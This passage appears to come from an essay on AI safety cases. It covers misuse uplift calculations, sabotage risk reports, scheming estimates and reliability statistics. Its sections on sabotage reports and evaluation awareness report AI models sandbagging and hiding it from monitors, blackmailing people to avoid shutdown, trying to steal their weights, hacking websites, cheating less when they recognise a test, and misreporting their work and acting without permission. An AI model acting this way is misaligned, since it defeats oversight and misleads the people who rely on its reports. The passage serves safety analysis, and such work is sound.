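| Which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra scored below all four warning levels, and on the first test it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On three of the tests, OpenAI also ran a version of the model trained not to refuse, so refusals don't explain its low scores on those tests. The warning levels are the weak point, because OpenAI called them difficult to set and based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A model could also help an expert in ways unrelated to predicting measurements.

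The tests are also valid only if the model tried. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on other tests and hide it, the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it. This shows that Astra can hide underperformance, but not that it tends to do so without being told. Still, a low score from Astra is weaker evidence of inability than one from earlier models.

OpenAI's framework has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so OpenAI doesn't have to show that Astra is below a higher threshold. But the label also doesn't indicate how far a model exceeds the Critical threshold. A future model that is ten times better at finding flaws would still be Critical, and safeguards that were adequate for Astra might not be adequate for it. The safety case for each new Critical model therefore has to compare the safeguards with what that model can do.

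### From red-team hours to a level of risk

Anthropic could show that its safeguards slow an attacker down, but not how much harm the delay would prevent. In the same month, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) proposed a way to calculate this. In its example, a hypothetical developer claims that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. A red team tries to get harmful help from the protected model and records the effort this takes. The developer enters the result into an uplift model, which estimates how much more often people would succeed in causing the harm with the AI than without it.

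As an example with invented numbers, suppose 200 people a year attempt some harmful project. Without AI, two of them (1%) would succeed. With the unprotected model, ten (5%) would, so releasing it without safeguards would add eight successes a year. The developer's acceptance criterion is at most one additional success a year.

The project takes 50 harmful answers. The red team spends 40 hours finding a way to get any at all. After that, the developer bans each account once it has received five such answers, and the team needs six hours to set up each account. The total effort is:

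40 hours + (10 accounts × 6 hours) = 100 hours

The developer estimates that one in ten of the 200 people would put in 100 hours. The other 180 would give up on the model and carry on without it. The 20 who persist would each raise their chance of success from 1% to 5%, which adds 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 successes a year, so the case passes.

Account bans matter because they add effort. If the developer took longer to notice misuse and banned an account only after 25 answers, the red team would need two accounts instead of ten, and the total time would fall to 52 hours. If a quarter of the 200 would persist for that long, the model would add 50 × 0.04 = 2 successes a year, and the safety case would fail.

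Response time matters when the effort suddenly drops. Suppose that once a year somebody publishes a working jailbreak, so that everyone gets the model's full help until the developer fixes it. During that period, the model adds successes at the unprotected rate of eight a year. If the repair takes a month, the total for the year is:

(11/12 × 0.8) + (1/12 × 8) = 1.4

This is over the limit. If the repair takes a week, the total is about 0.94, just under the limit. Clymer and his co-authors use a month in their example, as an arbitrary placeholder for a developer's conservative estimate of the time it needs to notice and deal with a growing risk. Their developer keeps the red team working after release so it can see the required effort falling and act before the risk crosses the threshold.

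### Which inputs are pessimistic

A developer can choose a pessimistic value for each input, but some of the choices are easier to defend than others.

| Input | Pessimistic choice | How the estimate could still be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the unprotected model | The most that testers could get from it | Better tools appear after release |
| Effort to get past the safeguards | The time taken by a skilled red team | An attacker is more skilled, or buys a method from someone else |
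| People who persist | A high share | Little is known about such people |
| Response time | The longest repair the developer expects | The developer never learns of a private jailbreak |
| People who try | A high number | The model itself attracts more of them |
| Success without AI | A low rate | Attackers have even less skill than assumed |

The cautious choice in the last row is easy to get wrong, because assuming more competent attackers makes the AI look safer. If a cautious author assumes that attackers are already competent and 4% of them succeed without AI, the unprotected model would raise their success rate by only one percentage point, to 5%, and would add two successes a year instead of eight.

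The developer can't assume the worst value for every input. If all 200 people persist, the model adds eight successes a year, just as it would without safeguards. At least one input therefore has to be an evidence-based claim, and in this example it is the share who persist. The case holds as long as that share is no more than 12.5%, so an estimate of 10% leaves little margin. The share is also the hardest input to measure, because a red team can show that the work takes 100 hours but not how many would-be attackers would do it, and the developer can't survey people who are planning serious violence.

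This is a good reason not to take the final figure of 0.8 too literally. The calculation is more useful for showing reviewers which estimate to question and for comparing changes to the safeguards. In the example, faster bans cut the added risk from 2 to 0.8, which a developer could discover before release.

### Testing whether novices benefit

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have left open the possibility of dropping a precautionary rating if better evidence shows that the capability is absent. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which novices do real laboratory work, some with AI and some without. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 153 novices and the AI models of mid-2025. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the full series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

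Too few people in either group finished for this result to show that the models gave no uplift, or to justify the developers in relaxing their assumption. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 in the AI group and five out of 76 in the other, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's, so the result is consistent with AI making novices much less likely to succeed and with AI nearly tripling their chances.

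A trial of this size could easily miss a dangerous effect. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with about 77 people in each group would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting such an effect would have required roughly 320 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues also estimated the uplift from the combined results of the individual tasks, which more people completed. AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is more informative, and its best estimate suggests some uplift even though fewer people in the AI group finished the whole series.

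The invented uplift model shows why the best estimate is not enough. Without AI, two people a year succeed. If AI multiplies that by 1.4, the best estimate, the unprotected model adds 0.8 successes a year, which is under the limit of one, and the developer could remove every safeguard. If AI multiplies it by 2.62, the upper end of the interval, the model adds about 3.2, more than three times the limit. To relax the assumption, the developer needs the result at the upper end to be below the acceptance criterion, and failing to find a statistically significant effect doesn't establish that.

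The trial has some value for a safety case because it suggests that an uplift of five or ten times is unlikely for these models, participants and tasks. It also supports the suspicion that written tests exaggerate how much a model helps in a laboratory. A developer could use it as one reason to lower an extreme estimate, after considering that real attackers might have more time than the volunteers, more practice with AI, or a few colleagues with training.

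The trial of mid-2025 models provides much less support for relaxing the assumption about later models. According to OpenAI's system card, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio recorded its highest score so far on a test of practical virology knowledge when it evaluated Astra in 2026. A newer model might also be better at noticing a beginner's mistake or explaining the next step, which the trial can't measure. A developer that wanted to drop the precautionary rating for Astra would need a larger trial that used Astra itself.

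## Assuming the model may be misaligned and arguing from evidence about its behaviour

A misaligned model is one with aims its developer didn't intend. The pessimistic assumption is that the model is misaligned and works against its developer, and the safety case must hold even then. Such a model would already be inside the company, writing its code and running its experiments, whereas a person who wants a model's help with a weapon has to get past the safeguards from outside.

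Treating the model as possibly misaligned is practical while it is weak or has little access, but becomes difficult once it does much of the developer's own work. Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 changes a week to a company's code, and an engineer can carefully check 100 of them in that time. The company would need 100 engineers to check everything, which would cancel much of the agent's expected benefit. An AI checker might be misaligned too, and a capable enough agent might hide flaws that no checker would find.

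Developers can instead relax the assumption and make a trustworthiness argument, which claims that the model has no dangerous goals it would act on. The main worry is scheming, where a model cooperates for now so that it can pursue its own goals later. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how a developer might use tests to argue that scheming won't lead to disaster, but warns that the argument depends on many assumptions that nobody had yet confidently satisfied. A year later Anthropic tried to make such an argument for a real model.

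### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses Claude Opus 4, which the company had released under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might skew the results of safety research, plant a weakness in code or copy its own weights to an outside computer. Anthropic examined nine such pathways and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no number because its staff couldn't agree on one. The company described the exercise as practice for obligations it might have later.

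Anthropic made three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, although it may misbehave in rare situations.

Only the claim about goals concerns the model's disposition, and it depends on the claim about hiding, because good behaviour in tests is evidence of good goals only if the model couldn't have faked it. The trustworthiness argument therefore includes an inability argument, which gets weaker as models become more capable.

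Anthropic ran three experiments on whether Opus 4 could hide what it was doing. In one, SHADE-Arena, the model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and must complete both without a monitor noticing the side task. When Opus 4 could write out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another, Anthropic asked it to do machine-learning research badly on purpose without a weaker model catching it. Generally, either the sabotage was obvious enough for the monitor to catch or the work was good enough to pass as an honest effort.

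The remaining experiment tested whether Opus 4 could sabotage its work rarely enough to survive spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did very badly, except when it could easily predict which work would go unmonitored. Anthropic acknowledged that better prompting might noticeably improve performance on all three experiments, so the results don't put an upper bound on what the model could hide.

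For the claim about goals, Anthropic relied mainly on an audit that used well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of human testing. The auditors found no sign of consistent hidden goals. In extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people who were about to shut it down, or to steal its own weights, but it nearly always did so openly. Some early versions also played the part of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's research papers, probably because their training data included published transcripts from that research. Anthropic reported that it had largely eliminated this behaviour.

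Anthropic tested the auditors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. The auditors found the flaw in both exercises. Anthropic also cited earlier Claude models, which had behaved after release much as they had in testing. This is some evidence against the possibility that a model behaves well only in tests, but weaker evidence against the possibility that it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic thought a model would need implausibly strong awareness of its situation to wait in this way.

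Anthropic made no significant use of interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. It expected interpretability tools to give firmer assurance in future against a model that deliberately undermines its tests.

### What METR's review changed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. METR had access to the unredacted report and other internal evidence. Its main objection was that hiding a bad motive may not be complex. Sabotaging an experiment takes many steps, but a model could learn in training to recognise a test at a glance or to avoid writing about certain goals. Anthropic's experiments on complex tasks provide little evidence about either habit. METR considered such hidden misalignment unlikely in Opus 4 because of the model's limited abilities and the experience with its predecessors.

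Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters to the claim about hiding, because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to keep the intention but not write it down. Anthropic changed its training practices for later models, partly so that it could rely more on their written reasoning.

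METR also considered the model organisms weak evidence, because their flaws were broad, frequent and easy to trigger. Auditors who found those flaws might still miss a rare or subtle one. METR's own checking was limited too, since it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's answers.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5

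In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic first explains why its experience with earlier models and its training methods make dangerous goals unlikely. It then presents the alignment assessment, whose value as evidence depends on the model being unable to undermine it, and argues that the model couldn't have done so.

The evidence now included interpretability research, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*. Anthropic found no consistent hidden objectives but couldn't rule out misbehaviour in particular contexts. It expected narrow misbehaviour, such as a backdoor created by poisoning the training data, to be especially hard to catch (NDTV, 2026).

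METR reviewed both the February text and a revised draft from March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March draft, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

In April, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, though the model still sometimes took concerning actions. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the company's point that the same model's failures could also be the most dangerous. People give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one but does ten times as much sensitive work, the company will have five times as many incidents.

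Anthropic reorganised the argument in its August 2026 risk report, which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The report has eight claims, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Most of them fit into a calculation that divides misalignment into three kinds. The risk from each kind is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm Anthropic would fail to prevent.

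| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would the company prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, across a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Two more claims cover what the table leaves out. One is that Anthropic's list of pathways to catastrophe is good enough, and the other is that the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low. The remaining claim, which supports nearly all the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the others would fail if this claim were false.

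An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk estimate can depend on whether models can hide what they are doing. Suppose a company believes they can't, and estimates a 0.5% probability of widespread hidden misalignment and a 40% chance of failing to stop the harm. The risk is 0.005 × 0.4, or 0.2%. If the models can in fact hide what they are doing, clean test results are only weak evidence of alignment, so the probability of misalignment might be 10%, and the monitors might miss the harm 95% of the time. The risk is then 9.5%, almost 50 times higher, because the mistaken belief made both factors too small.

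Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary work. But they make it harder to claim that misbehaving models always act openly, as Opus 4 nearly always did.

The claim that Anthropic would prevent the harm depends on monitoring. AI monitors examine much of what its models do internally, and a second stage removes false alarms before researchers review about 50 cases a week. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discards most genuine alarms. A METR employee who attacked the system found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

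Mowshowitz's most telling objection is that Anthropic can't be very confident it would catch a model trying to avoid attention, given what it has already missed. In 141,006 instances, its models had unintended internet access during an evaluation, and in three of those they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, which it began after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

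### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. The company attributed the change to recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but it raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. It also retroactively changed its February rating to "low".

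This explains an apparent difference between two later models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low", arguing from a comparison with its earlier model Fable 5. The rating for Opus 5.5, released in September, was "low". This doesn't show that Opus 5.5 behaves worse, because labels from before and after August can't be used to compare the models. The rating for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 in a different configuration, also changed. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of their shared system card from "low" to "very low". Seven weeks later, Anthropic's risk report rated the risk from Mythos 5 and Model 2 "low".

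The higher rating is more cautious, but Anthropic didn't tighten its assumptions. It kept the claim that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities and added an allowance for being wrong. It could instead have assumed that they do have such capabilities and asked whether its access limits and monitors would still contain the models. Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium" and noted that the labels have no strict definitions. Without them, a reader can't tell how large the allowance is or what evidence would raise the rating again.

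Anthropic was also less sure of its capability assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR later questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

### When a model recognises the test

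Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines any claim that rests on good test results, because the model may behave better in tests than in real use. In an experimental OpenAI training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI described in 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4, about 5% of the conversations produced by an automated auditor showed clear signs of it.

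These percentages don't directly measure how much of the evidence is lost. If a model recognises 20% of 1,000 test conversations at random, the other 800 are still informative. But suppose only 50 of the 1,000 give the model a realistic chance to do serious harm, and it recognises exactly those 50. The recognition rate is only 5%, yet the audit provides no evidence of how the model would behave when the stakes are real. The pilot report gives some reason to worry about this pattern. When Opus 4 suspected a test, it was generally because it doubted that anyone would put an AI in a position to take such high-stakes actions.

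The percentages may also be too low, since auditors can count only the suspicions a model puts into words. METR suggested in its 2025 review that Opus 4 might recognise tests without reasoning about them.

Recognising a test matters to the safety case if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic saw little change in Opus 4, but an experiment in the August 2026 report gave a more worrying result. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means, including cheating, then gave it impossible coding tasks, which encourage cheating. When they described the exercise as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that it was expected not to cheat. The version without this training cheated about as often with that description as without it.

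A model that had learned to cheat looked better when it knew what the testers were measuring. Anthropic had created this model deliberately, so the result doesn't show that its released models behave the same way. But it does show that the kind of model a test is meant to catch can score well if it recognises the test. Anthropic maintains that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the possibility this kind of safety case has to address.

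If an audit would expose 90% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one, an aligned model is ten times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. A pass therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 10:1 in favour of alignment.

| Share of misaligned models that see through the whole audit | Share of misaligned models that pass | Likelihood ratio from a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10:1 |
| 20% | 28% | 3.6:1 |
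| 50% | 55% | 1.8:1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1:1 |

In the second row, the 20% of misaligned models that detect the audit all pass, along with a tenth of the other 80%. Published rates of evaluation awareness can't be used in the first column because they count conversations rather than models. Nobody has measured the share of misaligned models that detect an audit, and doing so would require a realistic sample of such models.

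### Greenblatt's estimate

Likelihood ratios also show how much evidence a strong safety case would need. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a roughly 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the same figure in *Scheming AIs* (2023) for goal-directed AIs that are trained with standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme.

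In early 2025 Greenblatt could imagine lowering his estimate to around 3% if the model's design and experiments on model organisms were reassuring and the model behaved well in tests. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance of evidence that favourable. His acceptance criterion was a 0.25% existential risk over the lifetime of an AI company.

Converting probabilities to odds makes it easier to combine evidence with a starting estimate. A 25% chance of scheming is odds of 1 to 3, and 3% is about 1 to 32, so the favourable evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 11:1 to lower the estimate from 25% to 3%. Lowering it from 3% to 0.25%, which is odds of 1 to 399, takes further evidence with a ratio of about 12:1 (Greenblatt gives 13:1). This further evidence therefore has to be at least as strong as all the favourable evidence before it.

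This calculation counts every scheming AI as an existential catastrophe unless a further argument shows otherwise. This is pessimistic because a scheming AI might fail or never find an opportunity. Greenblatt would accept safeguards as part of the missing factor, because they can reduce the harm even if the AI is scheming. But he saw perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction would be infeasible without making the company totally uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction would be. A fourfold reduction would only bring 3% down to 0.75%.

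One reply is that 25% is too high a starting point. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that models such as DeepSeek's R1 know a great deal about AI training and can reason for many steps, yet their written reasoning shows no sign of scheming in ordinary training environments. Even a version whose developer hadn't trained its reasoning to look harmless showed none. With a starting estimate of 5%, the same favourable evidence would lower the probability to about 0.5%, and a further ratio of 2:1 would be enough. METR's objection applies here too, because a model may not write down everything that influences it, and models more capable than R1 would have less need to.

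Another reply is that 0.25% is too strict. Greenblatt has some sympathy for 1%, which would reduce the missing factor to about 3:1. But the criterion, like the NRC's temperature limit, should stay fixed while the evidence changes.

A developer might also hope to reach 13:1 by combining several weaker arguments. Two arguments with a ratio of 4:1 each would give 16:1 if they were independent. But an audit and a monitoring system are not independent if both rely on the model being unable to hide what it is doing, as they do in Anthropic's reports.

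Greenblatt's estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's rating of "low" for Mythos 5, since he was writing about more capable AIs. The numbers are also one person's judgement. They mainly show that two reasonable people with starting estimates of 25% and 5% can accept the same test results and still disagree by a factor of six about the remaining risk.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

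Evaluation awareness hardly weakens bad results like these as evidence. A misaligned model has a reason to look good in a test but seldom a reason to look bad, so a developer can act on a failure without first proving that the test was realistic. The results were enough to block a claim that GPT-6.1 Astra reliably did what OpenAI intended, though they don't show that it had dangerous goals. OpenAI would have needed that claim to trust the model with more freedom.

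The decision is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described it as normal business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that pleased users but did badly in sabotage tests would be a harder case.

OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If it uses the failed tests to guide that training, the next version may pass them because it has become more honest, or because it has learned what those tests check for. OpenAI would need tests it had kept out of training to tell the difference. Cancelling the release also does little to prevent sabotage inside OpenAI, where staff can still give the model access to code and experiments, so that internal use needs its own safety case.

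## How much evidence it takes to relax an assumption

Replacing a worst-case assumption with a measured failure rate requires enough tests to support that rate. The calculation is simplest when the system has passed every test.

Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of tasks, and each test is a task chosen at random whose result doesn't depend on the others. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the author runs enough tests that a system failing at rate p would pass them all only 5% of the time:

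(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a failure rate of 10%, the solution is n = 28.4, so the author needs 29 tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The nuclear engineers' 59 runs come from the same calculation with a failure rate of 0.05.

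The refund company had to show that its agent wrongly approves at most 10% of requests. Auditors who check 29 randomly chosen decisions and find no wrong approvals have shown this with 95% confidence. To allow for one wrong approval, they need to check 46. They also have to choose the sample size beforehand, because auditors who keep extending it until the result looks good will pass bad agents more than 5% of the time.

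The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not how likely an agent that passes is to be good. Suppose that 99 of every 100 such agents had an error rate of 10% and one made no errors. Nearly five of the bad agents would pass the 29-decision test along with the good one, so most agents that passed would be bad. To estimate the chance that a particular agent is good, the auditors also need to know roughly how likely that was before the test.

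### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation rules require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) and a paper by Butler and Finelli from the same year argued that nobody could establish such a rate before an aircraft entered service. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), the testing would be unaffordable, and engineers also couldn't convincingly show that the software had no faults.

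American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. By the same method, a developer would need about 30 million years without an incident to show that an AI system meets the limit of one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sample case.

Western aviation regulators ask for evidence that software was developed using good practice and don't require a statistical demonstration. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both evidence of high-quality production and independent checks, including statistical testing. Its approach has mostly applied to protection systems that don't individually need extremely low failure rates, because a plant has several layers of them.

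Layering safeguards can make it practical to test for a very low failure rate. If two safeguards each fail on one attempt in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one attempt in a million. About 3,000 tests of each would support the separate rates. But those tests don't show whether the failures are independent, and a trick that gets past one AI safeguard may well get past another that runs on a similar model.

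AI developers also have fewer other sources of evidence when testing doesn't provide enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An author who can't test for a very low failure rate may calculate one instead, but the calculation might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The overall risk has two parts:

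risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who makes a claim about a system's failure rate and is not certain of it. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the rate is at most 0.0001. The most pessimistic reading is that the rate is exactly 0.0001 if the claim is true, and that the system always fails if it is false. The overall chance of failure is then:

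(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 1) = 0.0101

About 99% of this comes from doubt about the claim, so improving the claimed rate hardly helps.

| Claimed failure rate | Confidence in the claim | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 0.0101 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 0.0100 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 0.0011 |

Certain failure is an extreme assumption, but even if the system failed only 1% of the time when the claim was false, the overall chance of failure would be about 0.0002, twice the claimed rate.

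Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The missing lithium-7 reaction in the Castle Bravo forecast was a modelling error. To estimate how often arguments are flawed, they use the retraction rate of scientific papers, which might be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription. Most such errors wouldn't overturn a safety argument. Nobody has a comparable count for AI safety cases, but a field this young is unlikely to do better than established sciences.

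A flawed argument could just as easily overstate a moderate risk as understate it. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, correcting almost any mistake that matters will raise it, because it can fall by at most one in a billion.

### Test evidence under the least favourable prior

Bayesian inference combines the test results with the prior, which is what the author believed before the tests. In principle, the author has to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed, requires only the part of the prior that the author can defend and fills in the rest in the least favourable way.

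*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines the chance that software has no faults with evidence about how often it fails. Suppose a safety case author is 90% confident that a simple braking monitor has no dangerous fault, and the monitor has just handled 1,000 demands without a failure. The author wants to know the chance that it will also handle the next 5,000. It will if it has no dangerous fault. If it has one, that chance depends on how often the fault causes a failure, about which the author claims to know nothing.

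A fault that caused frequent failures would probably have shown up in the first 1,000 demands. An extremely rare one probably wouldn't show up in the next 5,000. The least favourable fault is in between and causes a failure about once in 2,700 demands. A monitor with this fault would get through the first 1,000 demands 69% of the time, but through all 6,000 only 10.8% of the time. The chance of handling the next 5,000 is therefore at least:

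(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.108) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) = 0.94

Before the tests, the author could claim only 90%. A thousand successes have reduced the worst-case chance of failure from 10% to 6%, which is a real but modest gain. The same calculation gives these results for other periods and for a less confident author:

| Future demands, after 1,000 without failure | Worst-case chance of no failure, starting at 90% | Starting at 50% |
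|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| 5,000 | 94.0% | 65.2% |
| 10,000 | 92.7% | 59.6% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 51.6% |

The tests provide a lot of evidence about the near future but very little about the distant future. In the last row, nearly all the confidence comes from what the author believed before testing, so two reviewers who disagreed before the tests will still disagree after them.

A strong prior can save a lot of testing. Bishop and colleagues report that the 275 million test miles required for a self-driving car would fall to 69 million if the assessor were already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than the target. The driving then only has to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. But somebody has to justify the 90% with evidence from design, simulation or similar vehicles. Priors vary much more for AI, as the objections to Greenblatt's 25% estimate of scheming illustrate.

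An older result by Bishop and Bloomfield also depends on the fault most likely to escape testing and still cause failures. If software starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after a period of use t is at most N ÷ (e × t), where e is about 2.718. With 10 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the bound is 0.0037 failures an hour. The formula requires an estimate of the number of faults, which engineers can base on experience with similar programs, but nobody knows how to count the faults in a neural network.

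### Building confidence through operation

Since a successful trial supports a longer one, an operator can start small and expand. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping. They use the theorem above to calculate a confidence horizon, which is how much further operation the record so far can support. An operator who starts out 92% confident that a vehicle's self-driving function has no dangerous fault, and wants 95% confidence of no accident, can plan for about five times as much operation as the fleet has already completed. If the fleet stays the same size, two months without an accident would support another ten months of operation.

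A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If vehicles join at a constant rate, the horizon in calendar time is only about 1.45 times the period already completed. In one of the paper's examples, five industrial vehicles run for two years without an accident, and the operator then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to about 10 months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15 months.

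Use of an AI product can grow much faster than a fleet of vehicles. Suppose a model completes a million tasks in a pilot without an incident, and that record is enough to support five million more. If the developer then releases the model to users who generate five million tasks a day, that support lasts only one day.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification as a process that builds evidence in stages. Flight tests can't support a prediction about the whole life of an aircraft type, but they may support one about the few aircraft that fly in the first six months. Evidence from those flights then supports a prediction about a larger fleet over the next six months.

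The method has limits even for vehicles. It starts from substantial confidence that there is no dangerous fault, which is plausible for a simple braking monitor but not for a large model. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a safety case for a complex system could start from a very low failure rate instead of zero. But successes alone can then never support a lower rate than the starting one. If that rate is one in 1,000, even a billion successes won't lower it. A single accident also destroys the confidence that there is no fault, since it proves that there was one.

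Gradual expansion is less helpful when the accident would be catastrophic. A faulty system that operates for long enough will eventually fail, so an operator who starts with an 8% doubt that the system is free of faults still faces up to an 8% chance of an accident over its life. Proceeding in steps limits how much of that risk the operator takes at once, but it gives no useful warning if the catastrophe is the first sign of the fault. It works much better when smaller incidents would reveal the fault before a serious accident, which is why the paper recommends counting potential accidents as well as actual ones where the data allow it.

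### Why the formulas break for AI

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble future use. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo explain that testers should include each kind of demand in proportion to how often it occurs in operation, and derive a way to adjust the bound when the proportions differ.

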